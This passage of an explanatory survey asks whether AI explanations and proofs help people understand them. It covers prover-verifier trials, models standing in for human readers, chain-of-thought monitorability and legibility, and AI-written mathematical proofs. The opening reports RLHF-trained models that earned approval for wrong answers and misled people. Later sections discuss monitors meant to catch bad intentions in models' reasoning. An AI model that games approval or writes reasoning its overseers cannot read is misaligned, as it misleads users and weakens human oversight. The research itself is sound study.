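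The human results still stand after the critique. People accepted more wrong answers from the trained models, and Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat that part of the experiment or rerun the other two setups. Their work does weaken the claim that standard RLHF would have the same effect. The original experiment now looks more like a demonstration of what happens when a model can earn approval but has little opportunity to be right. Wen and colleagues told Chandna and colleagues that the reward model's limited information was part of the design, but their paper doesn't mention it.

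Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness, as Kirchner and colleagues did with their first prover. These models misled people much less often. People judging programs became more confident and better calibrated, but the arguments about stories were often so unconvincing that people chose "unsure". The result for programs seems to conflict with the finding that correctness-only training made maths solutions harder to judge. But a program has to run, which limits how strange it can be, whereas a maths solution can contain any amount of confusing text before the right answer. The two teams may also have trained their models for different lengths of time.

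### Since the 2024 trial

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a later trial with people that used a model trained in a prover-verifier game. Some newer work uses the game's structure without the training. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), for example, one off-the-shelf model questions another, and the result helps determine which answers to withhold.

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026; a different Zhang from the author of the role-play study) still cites Kirchner and colleagues for the human result. It adds a theory of what happens when the verifier is a person who makes mistakes. In this theory, the person asks for details, checks them one at a time, rejects the claim as soon as a check fails, and accepts it once enough checks have passed.

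Adding more checks makes a false claim more likely to be caught, but also makes a true one more likely to be rejected by mistake. Suppose each check lets a false claim through half the time, and the person carries out 95 per cent of checks correctly. A false claim then has well under a 1 per cent chance of passing ten checks, but a true claim is guaranteed only about a 60 per cent chance (0.95 to the power of ten), even if the model answers perfectly.

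Making each check easier can improve both figures, because the person makes fewer mistakes. A prover may make checks easier by putting one calculation on each line. However, Zhang and colleagues have to assume how reliable people are at each check, because a second model served as the verifier in all their simulations.

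## Using other models as stand-in readers

A researcher can use a model in place of human readers in two ways. One is to ask it how clear a text is, as in the rating studies. The other is to set it a task and see whether it does better with the text than without it. For the explanation of the medical test, the task might be to work out the answer for a disease that affects one person in 100.

Testing whether a model can solve a new problem after reading an explanation gives researchers a result instead of the model's opinion. However, a strong model can solve the problem without the explanation, so its success doesn't show whether the explanation helped. Researchers therefore need problems that the model can't solve alone, or questions that general knowledge doesn't settle, such as how another model will answer. They also need to compare the results with those of human readers, which few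 have done.

### Passing one model's reasoning to another

In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) call an explanation good if it leads a new reader to the intended conclusion. They used five reasoning models, which write a chain of thought before they answer. In each of 100 problems, a model read a patient's notes and had to calculate a clinical value. They replaced the model's own chain of thought with another model's, after a separate model had deleted any sentence that stated the answer so that the reader couldn't copy it.

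Sharing an explanation raised agreement between models' answers from 25 to 66 per cent. On a second task, where models had to infer an instruction from five examples, agreement rose from 54 to 62 per cent.

Much of the agreement on the medical problems was on wrong answers. The models averaged 29 per cent correct with no reasoning, and between 23 and 40 per cent when given reasoning from elsewhere, depending on its source. Two models can't both be right more often than the less accurate one is. So if pairs agree 66 per cent of the time and models are right at most 40 per cent of the time, pairs must give the same wrong answer at least 26 per cent of the time. Bad reasoning could also lower accuracy. GPT-OSS-20B got 45 per cent right with an empty chain of thought and 24 per cent with the smallest model's reasoning.

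Agreement therefore measures how strongly an explanation steers its readers, not how well they understand it. A reader who understood a faulty calculation might notice the fault. Pal and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a small DeepSeek model on the medical problems. Agreement among the models that read its reasoning rose from 11 to 39 per cent, but their accuracy stayed at about 30 per cent.

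In a small check against people, fifteen researchers in computer science or healthcare each read explanations of five problems and rated how clear the steps were, how easily the answer followed, and how confident they were that they had understood. The kinds of explanation that produced more agreement among models also got better ratings. But the correlation is based on only four data points, one for each kind, and Pal and colleagues advise caution.

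Two of the four kinds were patchworks, in which several models each wrote a candidate for every sentence and another model picked the one it could best predict. One patchwork got the best ratings and the other nearly the worst, so picking predictable sentences doesn't reliably make an explanation seem clear.

Pal and colleagues collected only ratings from people. They didn't ask the participants to do the calculations, because many lacked the medical knowledge, which is also a reason to be wary of the participants' ratings.

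### Weaker models as readers

A small model is a more plausible substitute for a novice, because it can do less on its own. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito collected about 84,000 chains of thought from 12 open-weight models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles from law school admission tests. They gave two small models, Phi-3-Mini and Llama 3.2 1B, longer and longer openings of each chain, and checked after each one whether the small model could reach the right answer. They used only problems that the stronger models had solved.

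Their main measure, first-order transfer utility, is the small models' accuracy averaged over openings of every length. If the small models got 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent right after each successive quarter of the reasoning, the score would be 50 per cent. A chain of thought that stated the answer early would also score well, so the researchers recalculated scores using only openings that ended before the answer first appeared. The ranking of the 12 models stayed much the same, with an average correlation of 0.84.

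Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked first in transfer utility, followed by OpenReasoning-32B and DeepSeek-R1. GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate model at 81 per cent, ranked 11th of 12, and Magistral Small ranked last. The abstract's claim that the highest-performing models rank lowest is too strong, because two of the top three in transfer, Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, were tied for third in accuracy. Roytburg and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and transfer utility, but the published ranks give only about −0.17, which is indistinguishable from no relation with so few models.

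Longer reasoning transferred better, with a correlation of 0.68. OpenReasoning-32B wrote 5,716 tokens on average, while Gemma 3 12B, which came seventh, wrote 686. Length doesn't explain the whole ranking, which stayed fairly similar after the researchers adjusted for it. The correlation is still worrying if small models are to stand in for human readers, because they can process thousands of tokens of reasoning, while a person would lose interest.

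How much a reader gets from compressed reasoning also depends on the reader. In *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026), strong models made nearly full use of the most compressed reasoning, while weaker models got less from it.

Roytburg and colleagues also had reward models, the kind used in RLHF, score the same chains of thought. On problems that all 12 models had solved, the scores from two of these reward models had almost no correlation with transfer utility (between −0.09 and 0.02), so a high score didn't mean that a weaker model could use the reasoning. Nobody had told the reward models to judge clarity for a weak reader, and a judge given that instruction might do better.

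Transfer utility predicted how well small models could check mathematics. When Roytburg and colleagues planted errors, small models that read reasoning with high transfer utility raised fewer false alarms (a rank correlation of 0.90 for Phi-3-Mini). On the science questions, no such benefit remained after adjusting for length. The researchers think the small models lacked the facts they needed and couldn't work them out from the reasoning. The study had no human readers, which the researchers list as a limitation.

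### Predicting what a model will say

Some explanations are about the model's own answers. If a model explains that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) tests whether such predictions are right. A model answers a question and explains its answer. A reader then uses the explanation to predict the model's answers to related questions, and the researchers compare those predictions with the model's actual answers. The reader can't succeed just by knowing about birds, because the model may give wrong answers about them.

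When an explanation implied an answer to a related yes-or-no question, the model gave that answer about 80 per cent of the time. In one failure, GPT-4 explained that a bacon sandwich would be hard to get in Casablanca because people there don't commonly eat pork. It then answered that pork belly would not be hard to find there. How plausible people found an explanation had no relation to how well it predicted the model's answers.

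Chen and colleagues also checked whether a model could replace the human readers. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) did the same for news summaries and medical advice in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*. The table gives Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The last two rows are averages over three annotators.

| Task | Two people | A person and a model |
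|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no factual questions | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Choosing the better of two replies | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| News summaries | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Medical advice | 0.74 | 0.65 |

The models (GPT-4 in the first two rows and GPT-4 Turbo in the others) agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, except on medical advice. But the people weren't reading as they normally would. Chen and colleagues had annotators pass a qualifying test and then judge whether an explanation logically implied an answer. Limpijankit and colleagues had them check whether particular pieces of information appeared in a text. Models that match people on such carefully defined tasks may still take different things away from an explanation.

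*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* tests something closer to ordinary reading and finds that model judges match people poorly. GPT-4's explanations raised people's prediction accuracy by only 2 percentage points, and with about 700 predictions in each condition, the true effect could be anywhere from slightly negative to about 7 points. Two model judges gained far more on average, about 15 points for the stronger and 31 for the weaker. On the questions that people also answered, the model judge agreed with the person's yes-or-no prediction only about 60 per cent of the time.

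Some of the difference may come from the set-up. The judges' averages cover more explanations and questions than the people saw. The judges could also apparently decline to predict, while the people had to guess every time. On one set of questions, the weaker judge's accuracy without an explanation was 40.5 per cent, which is worse than chance and would make sense if refusals counted as errors. If so, the explanations may have helped partly by getting the judge to answer more often. Even so, anyone who had tested these explanations only on models would have greatly overestimated how much they help people.

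Larger studies have used only models as predictors. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models explain their answers to questions such as whether a patient has heart disease. Five other models then predicted the first model's answer for a similar patient, with and without the explanation. The researchers measured the gain as a share of the largest gain possible:

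normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The normalised gain is the rise in accuracy as a share of the largest rise possible, so if explanations raise accuracy from 70 to 80 per cent, the gain is a third. Explanations from the 18 models produced normalised gains of 11 to 37 per cent, or 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy. For between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations, all five predictors were wrong. For example, GPT-5.2 said it would let a car carry on and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, because it avoided taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve and kill the men.

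On a different set of tasks, however, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that explanations gave five predictor models no overall benefit. After the researchers trained the explaining models, their explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they made confident, specific claims that were often wrong. If the same explanation can help one model and mislead another, the result depends heavily on the choice of predictor, and only a comparison with people could show which predictor to choose.

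### Asking a model whether a person could follow

In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) took the simpler approach of asking a model to score chains of thought. They wrote a prompt that turns any capable model into this kind of judge, which they call an "autorater". They want people to be able to spot a model's bad intentions in its reasoning, and hope developers will use the scores to notice if reasoning becomes harder to read.

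The prompt explains this purpose and defines two scores from 0 to 4. Legibility measures whether a typical person could follow the reasoning unaided, in the language of the question. Coverage measures whether the person who set the task could reach the answer from the written steps without further reasoning. The judge scores only correct solutions to difficult problems, and it doesn't deduct points for wrong turns that the model later corrects.

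The prompt also includes scored examples about a right triangle with sides of 3 and 4. A solution that gives only √25 = 5 gets 4 for legibility but 2 for coverage, because it skips the steps that lead to 25. A complete solution in German to a question in English gets 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage.

Emmons and colleagues first tested the judge on versions of one chemistry solution they had damaged by hand. They revised the prompt until the judge's scores matched the ones they expected, so this was not an independent check. They then damaged many more chains of thought automatically. To reduce legibility, they encoded the text, replaced words with nonsense or repeatedly switched languages, and the scores fell to between 0 and 50 per cent of the maximum. Deleting paragraphs or an important step lowered coverage, often without affecting legibility.

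These checks show that the judge can detect gibberish and large gaps, but not that it can tell which of two fluent explanations a person would understand better. A human judged the original chemistry solution to be perfect, but no panel of readers tried to follow the chains of thought or answer questions about them.

The results also suggest that the judge applied a generous standard for what "a typical, unaided human" could follow. Five reasoning models scored 97 per cent or more for legibility on problems that included graduate-level science. Most people couldn't follow reasoning at that level however well it was written, so the judge is probably recognising readable language and orderly steps. Scores were similar when Gemini 2.5 Flash replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, but both models come from the same developer and may make the same mistakes.

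Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's ability implicitly determines which steps a solution can skip without losing marks. The curse of knowledge could therefore distort coverage scores. They also advise against training models to raise these scores, since the scores might then stop measuring what they were meant to.

### Garbled reasoning and readable answers

The judge gave DeepSeek-R1 99 per cent for legibility. Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, seemed to find the opposite. In tests of 14 models, R1 and two others often mixed random words, nonsense phrases and foreign characters into their reasoning, then gave coherent final answers. Claude models were more legible. Within a given type of training, larger models tended to be less legible, and reasoning became less legible on harder questions.

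The R1 result did not replicate. The forum post *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* describes rerunning the experiment with the same code but a different company hosting the model. Average illegibility, as graded by GPT-4o, fell from 4.3 to 2.3. No chain of thought scored above 5, whereas the paper had reported 29 per cent above 7. The new host's version also answered more questions correctly, especially those where the original reasoning had been garbled. The most likely explanation is that the first host had set up the model badly.

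Jose replied that this was convincing and that the paper lacks good evidence for some of its claims. Jose also mentioned feedback that the grader had scored some legible but hard-to-follow text as too illegible. Jose thinks some other results are still interesting, including signs that models use the illegible text. In one test, cutting off the reasoning where it became illegible reduced accuracy by 53 per cent, but cutting off readable reasoning early would presumably reduce accuracy too.

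If some models really do write garbled reasoning but readable answers, training offers a simpler explanation than the idea that they write carefully only when someone will read the text. Reinforcement learning for correct answers rewards the final answer whatever the reasoning looks like, so the reasoning can drift away from ordinary language. A comment on *the unintelligibility is ours notes on chain of thought*, another forum post, suggests this for OpenAI's o3, whose reasoning included strings such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions".

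Kirchner and colleagues trained one prover only for correctness, and its working drifted in this way even though the prompt asked it to maximise the user's understanding. This supports the simpler account. To show that a model is sensitive to its audience, researchers would have to keep the model fixed, change only who it is told will read the text, and test whether those readers understand more.

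### Steps that look important

A chain of thought can be perfectly readable and still give a wrong impression of how the model reached its answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much each step of a mathematical solution mattered to the model that wrote it. They stopped the reasoning before the step, had the model finish 50 times from there, and counted how often it reached its original final answer. They then did the same from just after the step:

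importance = share reaching the same answer after the step − share reaching it before the step

In one geometry solution, the model made two remarks that look equally important on the page. It first wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup and should check again, which changed nothing. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, which raised the chance of its final answer from about 52 to 94 per cent.

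In the main test, only about 2 per cent of steps clearly changed the chance by more than 10 points. Du and colleagues asked four models to find these steps from the text. Fifty attempts give only a rough estimate of a step's importance, so even a perfect judge couldn't get full marks. The researchers therefore calculated the highest score a judge could expect. The best of the four models reached about a ninth of that score on problems like those used to build the test, and about a sixth on problems from another competition.

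Training the judges on measured importance helped, but mainly for wrong solutions. In those, 55 to 60 per cent of the steps that the trained judges ranked in the top 0.5 per cent were in fact important, compared with 8 to 16 per cent in correct solutions. Du and colleagues suggest that mistakes may be easier to spot, or that many wrong answers appear in the last step. After training, larger judges did little better than small ones, so the text may lack much of the information needed to judge importance.

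All the judges were models, so we don't know whether people would have found the important steps. The finding also doesn't make these solutions bad explanations. Writing down a calculation has a measured importance of zero if the model would almost certainly have done it correctly anyway, but a reader may still need to see it. Cutting every step with no measured importance could make the solution much harder to follow.

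### Knowledge that models share and readers lack

When one model can use another's explanation, it may be partly because both already have the information the explanation leaves out. Models' training texts overlap, and developers often build new models from existing ones. For example, at least three of the five models that Pal and colleagues used come from the Qwen family. The exam studies also found that models agree with one another about difficulty more than they do with students, so a large panel of models may amount to only a few independent readers.

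This shared background may have affected the results of Mayne and colleagues, who replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The original explanations were better by 2 to 4 percentage points of normalised gain, which suggests that models have some information about themselves that outsiders lack. But the replacements provided about nine-tenths of the benefit. Perhaps any sensible explanation of a diagnosis points to the same symptoms. Or the predictors and the explaining models may fill gaps in an explanation in the same way, which would help the predictors but not a person with different assumptions.

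Chen and colleagues met this problem when designing their test. If a model's explanation includes the claim that omnivores can use chopsticks, a person who knows that pigs are omnivores will expect the model to answer that pigs can too. But a model that wrongly classed pigs as herbivores would answer no without contradicting its explanation. A predictor with the same mistaken belief would predict that answer correctly, while the person would not. Chen and colleagues told their annotators to rely on human knowledge wherever the explanation left something out.

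Using a weaker model doesn't solve the problem, because weak models and novices lack different knowledge and skills. A small model may have seen "likelihood ratio" thousands of times and still multiply incorrectly. The patient can probably multiply, or use a calculator, but has never seen the term. An explanation that spells out every calculation would suit the small model but not the patient.

The most encouraging comparison with people is still Guo and colleagues' study of plain-language summaries, in which QAEval, which uses a model as a stand-in reader, succeeded. The questions were about the summary's content, so background knowledge probably helped the model less than it would on a transfer problem.

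## How mathematicians fare with proofs written by AI

Someone who can't follow an explanation usually has to wonder whether it is wrong. Mathematicians can now rule that out by having a computer check the proof. They usually use Lean, a programming language in which people or AI systems write proofs, and a small program checks every step. In 2026 AI systems settled several famous open problems, and mathematicians began to discuss correct proofs that few or no people understood.

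These readers' comments are observations, and there seems to be no experiment in which one group read an AI-written proof, another read a person's proof of the same theorem, and both took a test. Still, the readers were trying to use the proofs, and some describe exactly where they had trouble.

### A proof that nine mathematicians rewrote

The unit distance problem asks how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In 1946 Paul Erdős showed that a square grid gives slightly more than n pairs. He conjectured that no arrangement exceeds n by a fixed power, so that for large n there are always fewer than, say, n^1.01 pairs. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter proof that people had worked through and simplified, along with comments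 from each of its nine authors.

One of them, Arul Shankar, explains the main idea in a way outsiders can roughly follow. The points of Erdős's grid are numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers. Erdős kept that number system fixed and brought in more and more primes, while the model kept the primes fixed and moved to larger and larger number systems.

Shankar thought the original was "quite well written up", and Daniel Litt quickly became convinced that it was correct. The model had produced the mathematics in one attempt, but people had then improved the exposition of that text with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

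Mathematicians had more trouble with the argument than with the prose. The model's proof used many primes, once each, and had to keep another quantity small as the number of primes grew. After reading it, Will Sawin saw that a single prime is enough if the construction uses it to a high power. Alon and colleagues call the original argument "unnecessarily subtle". They also couldn't tell why the model had built its number systems from extensions of degree three when degree two is simpler to write down. The only clue was a line in its chain of thought about possible "nuisances". Melanie Matchett Wood adds that the model's paper left out references to closely related work, which makes it harder to see which part is new.

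Sawin then did something close to a transfer test by improving the construction. In the nine-author version, the exponent exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. According to Senger (2026), in *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*, Sawin soon raised the exponent to about 1.014. It's hard to improve a construction that much without knowing what each part is for, so at least one expert understood the model's idea very well.

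These readers were unusually well prepared, though. Even Timothy Gowers, who won a Fields Medal for work in other areas, writes that he lacks the background in algebraic number theory to assess the proof in detail. He suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest list of hints from which an expert could reconstruct it. For this proof, the first hint would be to look for a counterexample, which few people had seriously tried.

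Formal code contains no such hints. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a Lean version of the disproof that is 14,831 lines long and assumes two earlier results. Another AI system's version has about 33,000 lines. Both confirm the theorem, but a reader would have to extract Shankar's two-sentence explanation from the code.

### Proofs that nobody has read through

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had found a "singularity" in the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reported the result that day. The proof came as a 166-page text and 616,000 lines of Lean code. When the mathematician Gamburd (2026) wrote *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* soon afterwards, nobody had publicly said they had read the whole proof.

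Gamburd contrasts this with a related proof by Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who also had help from AI. Buckmaster explained its main ideas to Terence Tao in a half-hour phone call. This suggests that a proof made with AI needn't be hard to explain if a person knows its ideas. However, the call isn't fairly comparable to a written proof, because Tao could ask questions and didn't need every detail.

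Gamburd also argues that nothing in these systems' training favours a readable proof, since the reward depends on whether the proof checker accepts it. That is plausible, given that the maths solutions in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment became unreadable when only correct answers were rewarded.

The 166 pages that people read may differ slightly from what the computer checked. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) describes a preprint that compares the text with the code. In one place, the text needs four additional derivatives for an estimate, while the formal result it cites uses five. The preprint presents this as a mismatch between two documents and leaves open whether the written argument is correct.

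The extreme case is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, made with Claude and released in November 2026 as Lean code, with no paper to explain it. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its main library confirmed the proof the next day. Alpöge first said a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages, then admitted that this was a joke and that the real figure was 60,000. He added that he couldn't produce anything readable anyway and that most of it was probably unnecessary. The length therefore reflects how he and Claude worked as much as how hard the theorem is to explain.

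These cases may not be typical, because famous problems and vivid complaints get the most attention. In a quotation posted by theHigherGeometer (2026), Melissa Lee of Monash University recalls a senior colleague who tried to read one of OpenAI's papers and said that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin". That is one unnamed reader's view of one unnamed paper. OpenAI has released more than 700 manuscripts, and none of these accounts comes from a random sample of them.

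Most of those manuscripts won't get nine leading mathematicians to rewrite them. Cosme Llópez (2026), in *A Software Infrastructure Proposal for Mathematical Research with AI Agents*, argues that formal checking is getting easier much faster than understanding is. In a small example from the proposal, agents formalised everything in a co-author's bachelor's thesis in a couple of nights, but the thesis's author and supervisor had not yet examined the result in detail.

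### Too polished to learn from

In August 2026, before the autumn's results, Tao described two faults in AI-written proofs (*Mathematics in the Age of AI*, 2026). They often dwell on trivial steps and hurry through the most interesting ones, which better models may well fix. They can also be "too slickly written", so that routine and difficult steps look equally easy, and this fault could get worse as the writing improves.

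People who write proofs tend to leave traces of the steps they struggled with, such as an apology, an unusually careful lemma or a change of notation. Tao calls this "natural friction" and thinks it shows readers where to slow down. Polishing removes it along with the typos and clumsy phrases, so the text is easy to read but hard to learn from.

The explanation of the medical test covers every step in one sentence with equal emphasis, although multiplying the odds by 20 is much harder to understand than the rest. A teacher who had once been stuck on that step might warn that most people find it strange. Without such a warning, the patient may read past it and feel that everything made sense, which is the illusion of understanding. A model judging the explanation could easily make the same mistake, since a text that reads smoothly gives it little reason to lower the score.

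Tao's evidence is mostly his own experience. He reproduces a page from a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain, covered in notes he made as a frustrated young reader, and says that fighting through such papers taught him how Bourgain thought. But other readers, for whom this didn't work, may have given up. Difficulty also has to be in the right place to help. In Google's trial, simplified medical articles improved comprehension by removing difficulty, much of it in the vocabulary.

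To mark the hard steps, a model would have to predict which ones people find hard, and models ranked exam questions by difficulty only moderately well. Researchers could test Tao's idea fairly easily by giving readers either a polished proof or the same proof with its difficult steps marked, asking how clear it was, and then having them reconstruct the argument. If Tao is right, readers of the polished version should rate it at least as clear but reconstruct the argument less well.

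He proposes publishing a result only if its authors can give a clear, expert-level talk about it. He would consider a proof incomplete if no person can explain it, even after a computer has verified it. A talk with questions is a much better test of understanding than a clarity score, though it shows whether the authors understand the proof, not whether their readers do.

### Rebuilding Euclid from the definitions

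*AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, November 2026; not the Li team behind the exam study) looks for a measurable difference in style. The study had Claude Opus 4.6 prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements* three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra once each. For each proposition, the model received the statement and the definitions, common notions, postulates and earlier propositions it could cite, but not Euclid's proof. It had to list every item it used.

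The researchers compared these lists with the references in Thomas Heath's English translation, using Jaccard similarity:

similarity = items that both proofs cite / items that at least one of them cites

Two proofs with identical lists score 1, and two whose lists share nothing score 0. The three Opus runs averaged about 0.68 with one another and 0.37 with Heath. Some of the agreement among the Opus runs is due to their coming from the same model, but the other models' lists were also closer to Opus's than to Heath's.

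About 40 per cent of Opus's citations were to foundations (definitions, common notions and postulates), compared with 13 per cent of Heath's. Li and colleagues call this "building from the ground up". For example, Heath's proof of Proposition 5.18, on ratios, is by contradiction and uses three earlier theorems, while Opus checked the definition of equal ratios directly. Telling GPT-6 Astra to prefer established results made almost no difference.

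Part of the gap probably arises because the models had to list everything they used, while Heath leaves many obvious steps without a reference. About 73 per cent of Opus's proofs followed the same main steps as Heath's, usually with citations at a different level of detail. But the models also cited results from further back than Heath did when Li and colleagues counted only citations from one theorem to another, so the difference in citation practice doesn't explain the whole gap.

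Two of the researchers checked proofs for errors, but nobody tested how well readers understood the proofs. Li and colleagues expect that returning often to distant results makes a proof harder to read. That seems right for a mathematician who knows the standard theorems and would rather see them cited, but a beginner who has forgotten them might prefer a proof that starts from the definitions. Only a test with both kinds of reader would show whether this style is a fault.

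### How much repetition a proof avoids

In October 2026, Aryal measured the structure of formal proofs. The AI-written proofs came from 96 projects chosen at random from OpenAI's library. Aryal compared them mainly with mathlib, a large Lean library that hundreds of people have written and reviewed.

If a proof needs the same argument in three places, its author can write it out three times, or prove it once, name it and refer to it. Aryal calculates the size of each proof in three forms: with every argument written out wherever it is needed (S), with the author's own named claims wherever they save space (A), and with every repeated argument named where that saves space (G). Then

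realised share = sum of log₂(S/A) / sum of log₂(S/G)

where the sums run over all proofs in a collection. Suppose a proof has 800 steps written out in full, 400 with the author's claims, and 200 with every useful claim. The author has halved it once when it could have been halved twice, so the share is 50 per cent.

| Collection | All proofs | Proofs without automation |
|---|---|---|
| mathlib | 73% | 86% |
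| Human research projects | 61% | 82% |
| OpenAI | 31% | 55% |

The second column excludes proofs that call Lean's automatic tools. These tools generate long, repetitive stretches that no author could tidy up, and OpenAI's proofs call them more often. The gap is smaller without these proofs, but it remains.

The gap between 31 and 73 per cent is also smaller in practice than it sounds. By Aryal's averages, naming every useful claim would shorten OpenAI's proofs by about 8 per cent, and the claims they already contain shorten them by about 2 per cent. For mathlib, the figures are roughly 3 and 2 per cent. The existing claims therefore shorten both sets of proofs by about the same amount, but OpenAI's proofs contain more repetition to begin with.

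Compression is only indirect evidence of understanding. A person who sees that two arguments are the same can prove the point once, but the measure misses general lemmas that an author applies to different cases, which are often the most enlightening kind. It also measures the full proof that Lean checks, which people don't normally read.

A shorter proof can be a worse explanation. Aryal also found that 40 per cent of proofs in OpenAI's library would be shorter without their intermediate claims, compared with 13 per cent in mathlib. Most of these extra claims are used only once. In one of Aryal's examples, a proof that a ≤ c + 1, given a ≤ b and b ≤ c, first states that a ≤ c. That statement saves no space, so it counts as redundant, but a teacher would probably write it.

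### Explanations that readers can question

Tao expects AI exposition to improve considerably. He describes a trial in which experts refereed AI solutions to ten unpublished research problems for both correctness and exposition. For seven of the problems, at least one solution needed no more than minor revisions. These solutions came from models available to the public in May 2026.

Some mathematicians already learn from AI explanations. Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, reports that models are useful for tasks such as explaining unfamiliar mathematics but need a lot of supervision. Idrissi has two or three other models look for mistakes in a promising argument, then reads it critically. The blogger dynomight (2026), in *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, estimates a productivity gain of about 50 per cent, but says that the need to understand the mathematics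 limits the speed of the work. Both describe their own experience, and people judge their own understanding poorly.

The best evidence comes from a small experiment with students. In *Explorable Proofs*, Kambhamettu, Crichton and colleagues (2026) used AI to translate short written proofs into Lean and link each sentence to the code. A reader can choose a number, see every step worked out with that number, and trace which earlier steps a claim depends on. If the number violates one of the theorem's assumptions, the program shows where the proof fails.

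Sixteen computer science undergraduates studied one pair of theorems with this tool and another pair as ordinary text with a chatbot, for 15 minutes each. They then answered questions from memory. A grader who didn't know which tool they had used gave their answers an average of 2.59 out of 3 after the interactive proofs and 1.67 after the text and chatbot.

One theorem was that n(n+1)(n+2)(n+3) + 1 is always a perfect square, and one question was how to generalise it. A typical student who had used the interactive proof saw that the added number must change with the spacing between the factors, while a typical student who had used the chatbot still added 1. With a spacing of 2, for example, the added number is 16, and 1 × 3 × 5 × 7 + 16 = 121, which is 11².

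Some of the questions suited the tool because they asked how steps depend on one another and how examples test an assumption, which the tool displays. Students did about equally well in both conditions when they had to put scrambled proof steps back in order. The experiment compared the tool with a chatbot, which is also AI help, so it doesn't show how either compares with a good human explanation. Kambhamettu and colleagues designed the tool for simple undergraduate proofs, and its method already had trouble when a written proof and its Lean version factored the same expression differently.
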